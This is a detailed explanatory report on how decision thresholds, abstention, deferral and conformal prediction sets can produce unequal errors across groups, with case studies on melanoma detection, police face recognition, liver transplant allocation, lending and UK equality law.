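| True risk | Score | Error of the score | Decision | Extra cost per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 points too low | Treat (correct) | 0 |
| 25% | 15% | 10 points too low | Don't treat (wrong) | 25 |
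| 21% | 19% | 2 points too low | Don't treat (wrong) | 5 |
| 15% | 25% | 10 points too high | Treat (wrong) | 25 |
| 2% | 12% | 10 points too high | Don't treat (correct) | 0 |

The effect of an error depends on whether it moves people across the threshold, and in which direction. The largest error in the table does no harm, because the score and the true risk are both above the threshold. The smallest error leaves a whole group untreated, though the harm to each person is small. A group's ECE would be 0.20 in the first row and 0.02 in the third, so anyone who used ECE to decide which group needed help would pick the wrong one.

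An error can also favour a disadvantaged group. In the fourth row, the clinic treats people it should not, and the total cost rises. But if the treatment is a place on a care programme and an insurer pays for it, the group gains, because 15 ill people in every 100 receive help they would otherwise have missed. The same overstatement harms the group if the action is surgery or detention. The base PREVENT equation overstated heart risk for Korean adults, which would put more of them above a treatment threshold. The health-cost algorithm instead understated Black patients' illness at the cut-off for extra care.

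When places are limited, the threshold is set to admit just enough people to fill them, so a group loses places only if its scores are too low relative to everyone else's.

### Skin cancer detection

Dominique and colleagues studied melanoma detectors by applying one threshold to everyone and counting the mistakes in each group. At that threshold, the competition-winning model caught about 95% of melanomas. They used images from the competition and a second set, from a New York cancer hospital, that the model had not trained on.

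| | Lesions | Melanomas | Melanomas caught | Benign lesions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition: women | 4,727 | 90 | 93% | 28% |
| Competition: men | 6,255 | 171 | 96% | 30% |
| Competition: under 50 | 5,306 | 67 | 94% | 31% |
| Competition: 50 and over | 5,676 | 194 | 94% | 28% |
| Hospital: women | 324 | 32 | 94% | 56% |
| Hospital: men | 279 | 63 | 97% | 65% |
| Hospital: under 65 | 307 | 32 | 94% | 46% |
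| Hospital: 65 and over | 296 | 63 | 97% | 76% |

On the competition images, the model treated the groups similarly. At the hospital, it flagged three-quarters of benign lesions in patients aged 65 and over, but fewer than half of those in younger patients.

That gap does not prove that the model was miscalibrated by age. Melanoma was about twice as common among the older patients' lesions (21% against 10%), so even an accurate model would tend to give those lesions higher scores and flag more of the benign ones. Dominique and colleagues therefore tested calibration separately. They trained other models to predict, from facts such as age, sex and the lesion's location, which cases had scores above or below the true risk, then checked those predictions on cases not used to train them.

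The test rejected calibration on both sets of images. On the competition images, the evidence that the model overstated risk (test statistic 127) was much stronger than the evidence that it understated risk (8). On the hospital images, the two were about equally strong. Age was the patient characteristic most closely tied to the errors. But the test allowed no tolerance, so it could reject a model for an error too small to matter. Its statistics are also not in percentage points, and they don't show how many patients would have fallen on the other side of the threshold if their scores had been accurate.

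The study also provides little evidence about skin tone. Dermatologists grade skin from type I, the palest, to type VI. The hospital set had only 22 lesions on type IV skin, three of them melanomas, and none on types V or VI. The analysis found no strong link between skin type and miscalibration, but it could hardly have found one for dark skin. All of these results come from retrospective analysis of stored images, so the scores did not affect whether any patient had a biopsy.

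### One similarity threshold for every face

Face recognition systems turn each photograph into a list of numbers and measure how similar two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match. The similarity is not a probability, and the same value can mean different things for different groups. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) uses a single curve to convert similarities into probabilities for everyone. For FaceNet, an older model, the curve overstated the chance that two photographs of Asian faces showed the same person and understated it for White faces. At any threshold, false matches were therefore rarer among White faces.

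Five models were tested on 24,000 pairs of photographs from four ethnic groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest rates, at a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of all pairs showing different people. The "separate" columns show the gap after a correction that gave each group its own curve, based on its members' known ethnicity.

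| Model | Gap in true matches, one threshold | Gap in true matches, separate curves | Gap in false matches, one threshold | Gap in false matches, separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 21.1 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| MagFace | 10.7 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| ArcFace R100 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| AdaFace | 7.2 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| ArcFace R50 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

With one threshold, FaceNet recognised the same person in two photographs far more often in some groups than in others. Using a separate calibration curve for each group narrowed the gap in false matches for every model but widened the gap in true matches. One likely reason is that, as with the employer's noisy test, fewer calibrated scores reach a high threshold in a group whose faces the model distinguishes poorly. Calibrating each group therefore doesn't guarantee equal error rates. On a second benchmark, separate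 curves slightly narrowed the true-match gap for four of the models but widened it for FaceNet.

Brown and Russell warn that estimates of rare errors are noisy. Each of their ten test rounds had about 300 pairs of different people per ethnic group, so a 1% error rate means only three false matches in each group. Even if four groups had the same true error rate, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest. The original gaps of 1.7 to 2.1 points are larger than that, but the gaps that remain with separate curves are close to it. The true-match gaps for ArcFace R50 are also about what chance would produce.

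### Police searches

British police use a threshold of this kind when they search about 19 million custody photographs with facial recognition. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) ran the test and measured how often a search for someone not in the database returned a possible match. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the rates as 0.04% for White people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

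Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced it. The share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold is now in use, so the published error rates may not match those in daily searches.

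In terms of the formula, the forces treated missing a suspect as much worse than flagging the wrong person. The system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, so they bear more of the harm from wrong flags. Weighing the two errors properly would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which Wilding and Boffey don't report.

It is also unclear how many false matches led to harm. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every match, and the Home Office says neither may act on it without further evidence. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A year later, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that a few had relied on matches too heavily,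 according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A controlled test measured the error rates and the change in threshold is on record, but the evidence of what happened to the people the system flagged is only second-hand.

### Transplant waiting lists

Transplant records come closer to showing how a biased score affects treatment. Many countries rank patients waiting for a liver by their MELD (Model for End-stage Liver Disease) score, which uses blood tests to predict the risk of death within three months. One test measures creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. Women have less muscle on average, so they tend to have less creatinine than men with equally poor kidney function and receive lower scores.

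*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* (Wiering, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) studied 20,018 adults on the German waiting list between 2003 and 2017. Germany began using MELD in December 2006. Among transplant recipients who were not on dialysis, women had lower creatinine than men (0.94 versus 1.04 milligrams per decilitre), although their kidneys filtered blood more slowly (52 versus 69 millilitres a minute). Replacing each woman's creatinine with that of a man with the same kidney function raised women's MELD scores by a median of one point and a maximum of three.

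Women on the list received transplants at 0.89 times the rate of men before MELD (95% interval 0.81 to 0.98) and 0.77 times the rate afterwards (0.74 to 0.81). The intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Wiering and colleagues estimate that up to 731 transplants, about one in twelve, went to men instead of women as a result.

These figures describe transplants that patients actually received, but the missing points explain only part of the gap. Shorter patients wait longer, probably because many donor livers are too large for them, and adjusting for height raises the later figure from 0.77 to 0.85. Patients with liver cancer, most of whom are men, receive extra points, and adjusting for that diagnosis instead raises the figure to 0.82. The study compares two periods without a control group and doesn't isolate the effect of creatinine on transplant rates. The change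 is therefore better evidence against the allocation system as a whole than against the formula alone. Among both women and men, about 24% died or became too ill for a transplant within two years of joining the list.

Other accounts differ on whether the score created the gap or widened it. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* describes disparities that did not exist before MELD. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites research that found women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards. This matches the German pattern, in which an existing gap grew.

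A missing point can do more harm when decisions use fixed cut-offs. In 2012, the US gave extra priority to patients with scores above 35 and above 15. A woman who scores 34 when an accurate score would be 36 misses out on that priority, while an equally ill man gets it. *Sex Differences in Excess Mortality* finds that the pattern of deaths by sex changed after 2012 and suggests that the rule may have moved livers from women to men. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't show that the rule caused the change.

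Since July 2023, the US has used a revised score, MELD 3.0, which adds 1.33 points for every woman. In *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) compared 11,463 patients who joined the list shortly before the change with 15,619 who joined after it. Before the change, survival over 180 days on the list was 92.9% for women and 93.9% for men. Afterwards, it was 92.3% and 92.8%. They conclude that the new score failed to close the gap. In their figures the gap narrowed from 0.95 percentage points to 0.51, but each gap has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the study can't establish whether it really narrowed. The extra points for women also don't address the size of donor livers or the points given for cancer.

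In the US, a patient's waiting time for a kidney transplant starts once the estimated rate at which their kidneys filter blood falls to about 20 millilitres a minute. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that, for years, common formulas raised this estimate for Black patients, which could delay the start of their waiting time. If a formula raises the estimate by 16%, a patient with a true rate of 18 has an estimate of 20.9 and does not qualify until the true rate falls to about 17.

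In 2022, the US transplant network required hospitals to use kidney-function formulas without race, and hospitals later had to correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital regained waiting time (mean 2.7 years, median 1.7). Another 104 could not show that they qualified because the necessary laboratory records were missing. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from real waiting lists and measures each person's delay. However, the figures depend on the new formula being right, and they don't show how many patients would have received a kidney sooner.

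### When a refusal stops the learning

A threshold can also keep a group's estimate uncertain, because people who are refused produce no new records. Suppose a lender earns $300 when a borrower repays a loan and loses $1,700 when one defaults. The formula puts the threshold for refusal at a default risk of 300 / 2,000, or 15%, so the lender should approve groups that repay more than 85% of the time.

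To be cautious, the lender approves a group only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its repayment rate is above 85%. With n past loans and a recorded repayment rate of 90%, that lower bound is

0.90 − 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / n)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 90% | 90% |
| Past loans on record | 4,000 | 40 |
| Lower bound | 89% | 81% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |
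| Loans on record after 1,000 more applications from each group | 5,000 | 40 |

Group B's interval is correctly wide, so recalibration would not help. The harm comes from a rule that treats a lack of records as a high risk of default. The rule also costs the lender money, since loans to group B would earn an average of 0.90 × $300 − 0.10 × $1,700 = $100 each. Refusing those loans then prevents the group from building up more records, much as refusals keep credit files thin in the mortgage market that Blattner and Nelson studied.

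Using the recorded average instead of the interval would reduce the problem but not remove it. With 40 loans, a group that truly repays 90% of the time has about a 10% chance of a recorded rate below 85%. The lender would then refuse the group and never discover the mistake. Under the cautious rule, the chance of refusal is about 78%. With 4,000 loans, the chance of refusal is close to zero under either rule.

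*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models the same problem in hiring. A series of employers learn from past hires how well workers' features predict their skill. With some probability, early errors lead them to underestimate the minority group, so they pass over even its best candidates. Employers then never collect the data that would correct the error, which the paper calls perpetual underestimation. The paper measures the loss as regret, the shortfall compared with always hiring the best candidate. When the groups are equally able, perpetual underestimation makes regret grow in proportion to the number of hires. This theoretical result assumes unprejudiced employers and doesn't show how often perpetual underestimation occurs among real ones.

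The lender can again solve this by lending to some people the rule would refuse. If the recorded rate stayed at 90%, the bound would pass 85% at 139 loans, or 99 more than the lender has. But the recorded rate could easily come out a little lower, so for about a 90% chance of passing, the lender would need roughly 380 loans on record, or 340 more than it has.

Whether the lender makes or loses money on those 340 loans depends on the group's repayment rate, which the lender is trying to learn. If the rate is 90%, the loans earn about $34,000. If it is 80%, each loan loses $100 on average, and the lender loses about $34,000 unless it stops early. Borrowers also bear some of the risk, since between 34 and 68 of them would default and damage their credit records.

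A single lender may still refuse to experiment when the expected profit is positive. If repayments appear in shared credit files, rivals can use the results without taking any risk. The employers in the hiring model have a similar problem, because each cares only about its own immediate hire, while the benefit of learning about an unfamiliar group goes to those who hire later.

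## Systems that withhold or hand over uncertain predictions

A confidence threshold can also determine whether a model gives a prediction at all. Abstention means withholding predictions that fall below it, and deferral means passing those cases to a person or another system. Developers use both to stop a model's least reliable answers from causing harm. This can work for a population as a whole but make the remaining answers less accurate for one group, or send more of that group's cases to slower and less consistent decision-makers.

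### How abstention works

The developer trains a model to answer every case, then runs it on a separate set of cases and records its confidence in each answer. If the model should answer 80% of cases, the developer sets a confidence threshold so that 80% of the recorded values are at or above it. The same threshold usually applies to everyone.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. If 70 of those errors are among its 200 least confident answers, withholding those 200 leaves 30 errors in 800 answers, and the error rate falls from 10% to under 4%. If a radiologist then reads the 200 withheld scans and gets 20 wrong, total errors fall from 100 to 50, and the radiologist has read a fifth of the scans.

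This is a good result for a method that needs no retraining. The method works as long as wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, which is not the case for some groups.

### Shortcuts and confident errors

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the answer in most of the training data but fails for some cases. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid on X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead. This shortcut gives the right answer for most patients, but it misses fluid in patients without a tube, and the model may be as confident about them as it is about healthy people. Patients with fluid but no tube need the model most, because their doctors may not yet have found the fluid.

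The table shows how abstention can affect such a group. The shortcut fails for 100 people and works for most of the other 900. The system withholds its 200 least confident answers, 50 of them for people in the smaller group.

| | Shortcut fails | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers: right / wrong | 40 / 60 | 810 / 90 | 850 / 150 |
| Accuracy of all answers | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| Withheld: right / wrong | 30 / 20 | 90 / 60 | 120 / 80 |
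| Answers given: right / wrong | 10 / 40 | 720 / 30 | 730 / 70 |
| Accuracy of answers given | 20% | 96% | 91% |

Keeping only the answers above the confidence threshold raises overall accuracy from 85% to 91% but lowers accuracy in the smaller group from 40% to 20%. In that group, the threshold keeps two-thirds of the wrong answers and only a quarter of the right ones. The model is right about these people mainly when other evidence outweighs the shortcut, and the conflict between the two lowers its confidence.

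### Five datasets

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether this happens with real models. They chose five datasets in which earlier research had found shortcuts, and grouped each dataset's examples by the right answer and the misleading clue. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything.

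| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as the model answers less |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this celebrity blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | A tube or other support device | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
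| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Rises at some thresholds, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets when the model abstained on its less confident predictions. On CelebA, blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs and tended to be the group with the lowest accuracy. The model's more confident answers about them were more likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, abstention raised accuracy in every group, but least in the worst one. When the model went from answering every case to answering half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. The gap between them grew from 12 points to 20, which meets the first section's definition of amplification for the answers given.

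These results used softmax confidence, the network's own output probabilities. Jones and colleagues also tried dropout, the method in the breast X-ray study, and treated a small spread across ten runs as high confidence. The pattern was similar, but the results were slightly worse, with a larger drop in accuracy for the worst group on Waterbirds.

The study shows that abstention can widen gaps, but not how often it does so in practice. The Waterbirds images are birds pasted onto chosen backgrounds, and Jones and colleagues selected X-rays so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of training cases. Several of the groups also have no social meaning.

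### Comparing abstention with a group-blind reference

A gap between groups can widen simply because they start with different accuracy. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a "group-agnostic reference", which gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random without regard to group. In the worked example, the system keeps 730 of 850 right answers (86%) and 70 of 150 wrong ones (47%). Applying those shares to the smaller group leaves about 34 right answers and 28 wrong ones, an accuracy of 55%. The reference would have raised the group's accuracy by 15 points, whereas the real system lowered it by 20.

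On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than under the reference. The reference serves only for comparison, because building it requires knowing which answers are right.

### The margin distribution

Jones and colleagues explain the results with a quantity they call the margin, which is the confidence of an answer with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale where zero means the model is completely unsure. At a threshold τ, the system gives right answers with margins of at least τ and wrong answers with margins of −τ or below, and withholds everything between. If F(m) is the share of a group's margins below m, the accuracy of the answers given is

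accuracy(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Raising the threshold removes the middle of the distribution, so the result depends on the sizes of the two tails. The table shows three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy of all answers | Answer rate at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
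| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The theorem covers symmetric distributions whose lower half meets a technical condition, including bell curves and symmetric mixtures of two bell curves. For these distributions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and never increases accuracy if the model is right less often than that. A model can therefore improve on average while getting steadily worse for a group that starts below 50%, as the worst group on CelebA did.

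Groups that start above 50% accuracy usually gain accuracy, but less than they would under the reference. If the first two groups in the table are the same size, the reference would raise the weaker group's accuracy from 60% to 77%, but it actually rises to 68%. Jones and colleagues prove that the weaker group never does better than the reference at any threshold when the groups' margins have the same bell-like shape and differ only in their average. The margins on CheXpert-device came close to this pattern.

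A system first withholds answers with confidence near zero, and about half of these are right in any group. To match the reference, the worst group's margins must be more concentrated near zero than other groups' margins, by at least the ratio of the error rates. If the worst group's error rate is 25% and everyone else's is 5%, the worst group needs at least five times the density of borderline cases. It rarely met this condition in simulations with bell curves.

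The theorem did not apply to the worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Their accuracy was above 50%, but their margin distributions were not symmetric because they had a long tail of confident errors. As the model answered less often, accuracy in these groups first rose and then fell.

### Training for equal accuracy

Because large initial gaps make the reference harder to match, Jones and colleagues tried reducing them before adding abstention. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. This discourages shortcuts that fail for one group, because that group's errors dominate the training.

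Models trained with group DRO had similar accuracy across groups, and abstention improved accuracy on the worst group at about the same rate as the reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Equal accuracy does not guarantee this, because two groups can have the same accuracy but margin distributions with different tails. But in these experiments, group DRO also made the groups' margin distributions much more alike.

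Some of the remaining exceptions may reflect bad labels. On MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups fell when the system answered very few cases. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 highest-confidence examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled, so the model may have been right about many of them.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which many developers don't have. It also requires someone to identify the shortcut in advance. A hospital that recorded patients' race but not whether they had chest tubes could not use group DRO to protect the untreated patients in the X-ray example.

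### Later tests

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) is a partial replication that tests three models of a newer kind. These models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird". They were not trained on the test datasets, so any reliance on backgrounds came from their original training.

On Waterbirds, with the threshold set to answer about 80% of images, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six set-ups. For OpenAI's CLIP model, the worst group's error rate was 28.1%, compared with a reference of 22.7%. The answer rate of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Placing the same bird on a different background also changed the confidence score. On NICO++, a set of everyday photographs in six kinds of setting, no group's error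 rate was clearly above the reference, so the effect depends on the data as well as the method.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to even out the answer rates by replacing their original score, the difference between the model's two highest class scores, with the highest score alone. This cut the Waterbirds gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, the same change raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For CLIP, adding random noise to the original score would have done at least as well on both the gap and overall error. Noise is a useful comparison because withholding answers at random gives every group the same answer rate but catches no errors.

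Results on records about people are less dramatic. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested several ways of measuring uncertainty on five standard datasets, including COMPAS. The table shows their results for predicting income from US census data. The last column is the difference between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group in the share of people predicted to have a high income.

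| Method | Answer rate | Error rate | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 100% | 22% | 18 points |
| Withhold at random | 88% | 22% | 17 points |
| Withhold the least certain, most accurate method | 83% | 18% | 19 points |
| Answer everyone, with predictions adjusted to equalise the groups | 100% | 23% | 3 points |

Withholding uncertain predictions reduced errors by almost a fifth but left the gap unchanged overall, even though Rosenblatt and Witter chose each method's answer rate partly to improve fairness. It widened the gap on some datasets and narrowed it on others, much as withholding predictions at random did. The people whose predictions were withheld were mostly similar to everyone else.

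This doesn't contradict Jones and colleagues, because the benchmark measures gaps in predictions, which can stay the same while gaps in accuracy grow. Its datasets were also not chosen for strong shortcuts. The benchmark is good evidence that abstention does not remove unequal outcomes, but weak evidence about whether abstention amplifies errors.

### Who gets withheld

Abstention may withhold answers from one group more often than from others, even if it makes the answers every group receives more accurate. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups. That is plausible where a small sample lowers confidence, but earlier sections described models that were as confident about rare groups as about common ones.

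*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines a model that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly and was set to withhold 20% of its predictions. The model withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. Rates rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils face harder questions.

In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) examined how the rate depends on the developer's choices. They used German employment records to predict whether a newly unemployed person would still be out of work after a year, and built 900 versions of the system by varying the model, the inputs and the training data. Each version gave a prediction set for each person, and a case was ambiguous if its set contained more than one answer. An employment office could pass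 such cases to a caseworker.

Ambiguous cases were generally less common among non-Germans than overall, although the rate varied widely between versions. When the task had three possible answers, non-Germans had more ambiguous cases than average in some versions and fewer in others. The prediction sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but for non-German women the median across versions was 88.6%. Models based on decision trees made the most confident predictions and left out the true answer more often for these women. A group can therefore be harmed when an overconfident system refers too few of that group's cases.

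Broden and colleagues measured who might be referred. They warn that referral could expose some groups to delays, extra scrutiny and inconsistent judgement, but they did not observe any caseworkers, so they did not test whether these harms occur.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that requiring the same error rate for every group means fewer answers for a group with a persistently high error rate, as happened to speakers of African languages. Equalising the answer rates instead would mean accepting more errors in that group.

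Institutions could also misuse these systems deliberately. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could cite uncertainty as a reason to withhold decisions from people it would rather not serve. The paper recommends reporting results by group and documenting what happens to withheld cases.

### What happens after the handover

Jones and colleagues studied only the answers a model gives, but a complete system also deals with the withheld cases and can have a different result. If a person reviews the 200 withheld cases in the worked example and gets 80% right in both groups, the smaller group has 10 right answers from the model and 40 from the reviewer. Its accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, while everyone else's rises from 90% to 93%. The gap narrows from 50 points to 43, although it widened to 76 among the model's own answers.

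The model was right on 60% of the withheld cases in each group, so a reviewer who is right less often than that lowers accuracy. If the reviewer gets 80% right for the larger group but only 50% for the smaller group, the smaller group's accuracy falls to 35% and the gap between the groups grows to 58 percentage points.

People's accuracy can also depend on which cases they receive. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, which appeared in about 3% of training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with the condition. This may be sensible if the model reads those cases badly, but it means the condition is more common among the cases the reviewer sees than among all cases.

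To test the effect on people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants to classify 150 deferred galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. Participants who saw a lopsided mix were less accurate on the more common type than participants who saw a balanced mix. Based on exploratory analysis, the researchers suggest that people expect a rough balance and begin to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and the classes were not social groups, so the result shows only that designers can't assume a reviewer's accuracy stays fixed.

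A 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, cited by Pesenti and colleagues, had more favourable results. People felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases a model had deferred than on randomly chosen ones. Direct evidence about patients or borrowers is scarce. According to *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), fairness benchmarks in medical imaging do not test deferral.

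### A neutral threshold under UK law

Sargeant and colleagues examine whether withholding predictions unequally could be unlawful under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They compare abstention with "selective friction", which shows the decision-maker every prediction and marks uncertain ones with a yellow flag. Their two hypothetical cases are a lender assessing loans and a judge using a reoffending score.

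Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and the law allows almost no justification for it. A rule based on a stand-in for the characteristic can also count as direct discrimination, but courts have generally required a very close match, like that between pregnancy and sex. Sargeant and colleagues think uncertainty is too loosely linked to protected characteristics to meet this standard, because it also depends on data quality, sample size and how well the model fits.

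The more likely claim is indirect discrimination, in which a rule applies to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A confidence threshold is such a rule. If it withholds more predictions for one ethnic group, members of that group wait longer for a loan decision and depend more on individual loan officers' judgement. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference in process is itself a disadvantage, and that the claim is stronger if the extra uncertainty comes from miscalibration that the lender could have corrected.

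The lender could still defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing mistaken refusals. It would need evidence that withholding predictions reduces them, and a court would ask whether a less discriminatory method was available. Sargeant and colleagues suggest recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, or a warning flag. Setting separate thresholds by race or sex seems legally risky, because it would treat people differently on those grounds.

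Public bodies, unlike private lenders, have a further duty to look for such problems. In a case about live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether its software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that it was.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag because it keeps everyone in the same process and discards no information. A prediction that is only slightly better than chance may still help a loan officer with a borderline application. This makes the flag easier to defend as proportionate, but they acknowledge that it has not been proven to lead to better decisions.

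They worry most about cases where the model predicts that an applicant will repay, the flag marks the prediction as uncertain, and the lender refuses the loan. If lenders do this more often to minority applicants, the flag harms the people it was meant to protect. Sargeant and colleagues cite research by Angelova and colleagues, which found that most human overrides either were no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. That finding also counts against abstention, which leaves people to decide without any prediction. People may also ignore the flag. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing the model's prediction on deferred cases pulled people's answers towards it.

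Data protection law could encourage superficial review. Since a 2025 reform, UK organisations that make significant decisions solely by computer must let people contest them and obtain human intervention, but these safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved. A lender might therefore add a reviewer who approves almost every prediction, flagged or not. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the uncertainty, the flag and the reviewer's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. These logs would also help show whether reviewers override flagged predictions at different rates for different groups, which they leave for future research. To show which design leads to better decisions, an organisation would need to assign similar cases at random to abstention, a flagged prediction or an unflagged one, and compare errors and waiting times across the three.

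## Prediction sets and the people who use them

A system can give several possible answers instead of withholding an uncertain prediction. A model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs might return "eczema or psoriasis" for one patient and a list of six conditions for another. Conformal prediction builds these prediction sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate is an average over everyone, so some groups can get sets that miss the true answer more often, or sets too long to be much help.

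### How conformal prediction builds a set

The method works with any trained model. To aim for 90% coverage, a developer takes four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a case. A simple one is 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer.
2. Take held-out cases, which the model did not train on, and compute the score of the true answer in each. Suppose there are 99.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and find the one at position 0.90 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. This is the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
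4. For each new case, include every answer that scores 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives eczema 0.60, psoriasis 0.25, ringworm 0.10 and acne 0.05, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If it gives five conditions 0.20 each, the set contains all five.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 held-out ones, the score of the patient's true condition is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long sets.

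The 90% coverage is an average over new patients and over possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out cases, the coverage of any one threshold typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 999 by about 1 point. The guarantee fails if the clinic's patients differ from the held-out ones. It also applies to the recorded diagnoses, so if doctors missed a disease in the held-out cases, the sets will tend to miss it too.

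### How 90% can mean 82%

Suppose that 80% of patients belong to a majority group and the system uses one threshold for everyone.

| | Patients | True answer in the set | True answer left out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 800 | 736 | 64 | 92% |
| Minority | 200 | 164 | 36 | 82% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The prediction sets include the true condition for 90% of patients overall, but the minority makes up 20% of the patients and 36% of the misses. A doctor who relies on the 90% figure to rule out unlisted conditions will be wrong for 18 in every 100 minority patients, rather than the expected 10. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* that a single threshold always causes some distortion of this kind when the groups' scores have different distributions.

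Ideally, coverage would be 90% for each individual. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the population. If the features include continuous measurements, no earlier patient is exactly like the next one, so the data cannot rule out that the outcome behaves differently for that exact combination of features. A method that guarantees coverage for every patient in every possible population must therefore allow for almost any outcome, and for numerical outcomes its intervals would have infinite average length.

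Weakening the guarantee helps little. Suppose the aim is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A developer could achieve this by building sets with 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell within one tenth of the patients, they would amount to 5% of that tenth. But such sets are very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The difficulty is that the guarantee must hold for every subgroup of that size, including those nobody would think to define.

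### Calibrating each group separately

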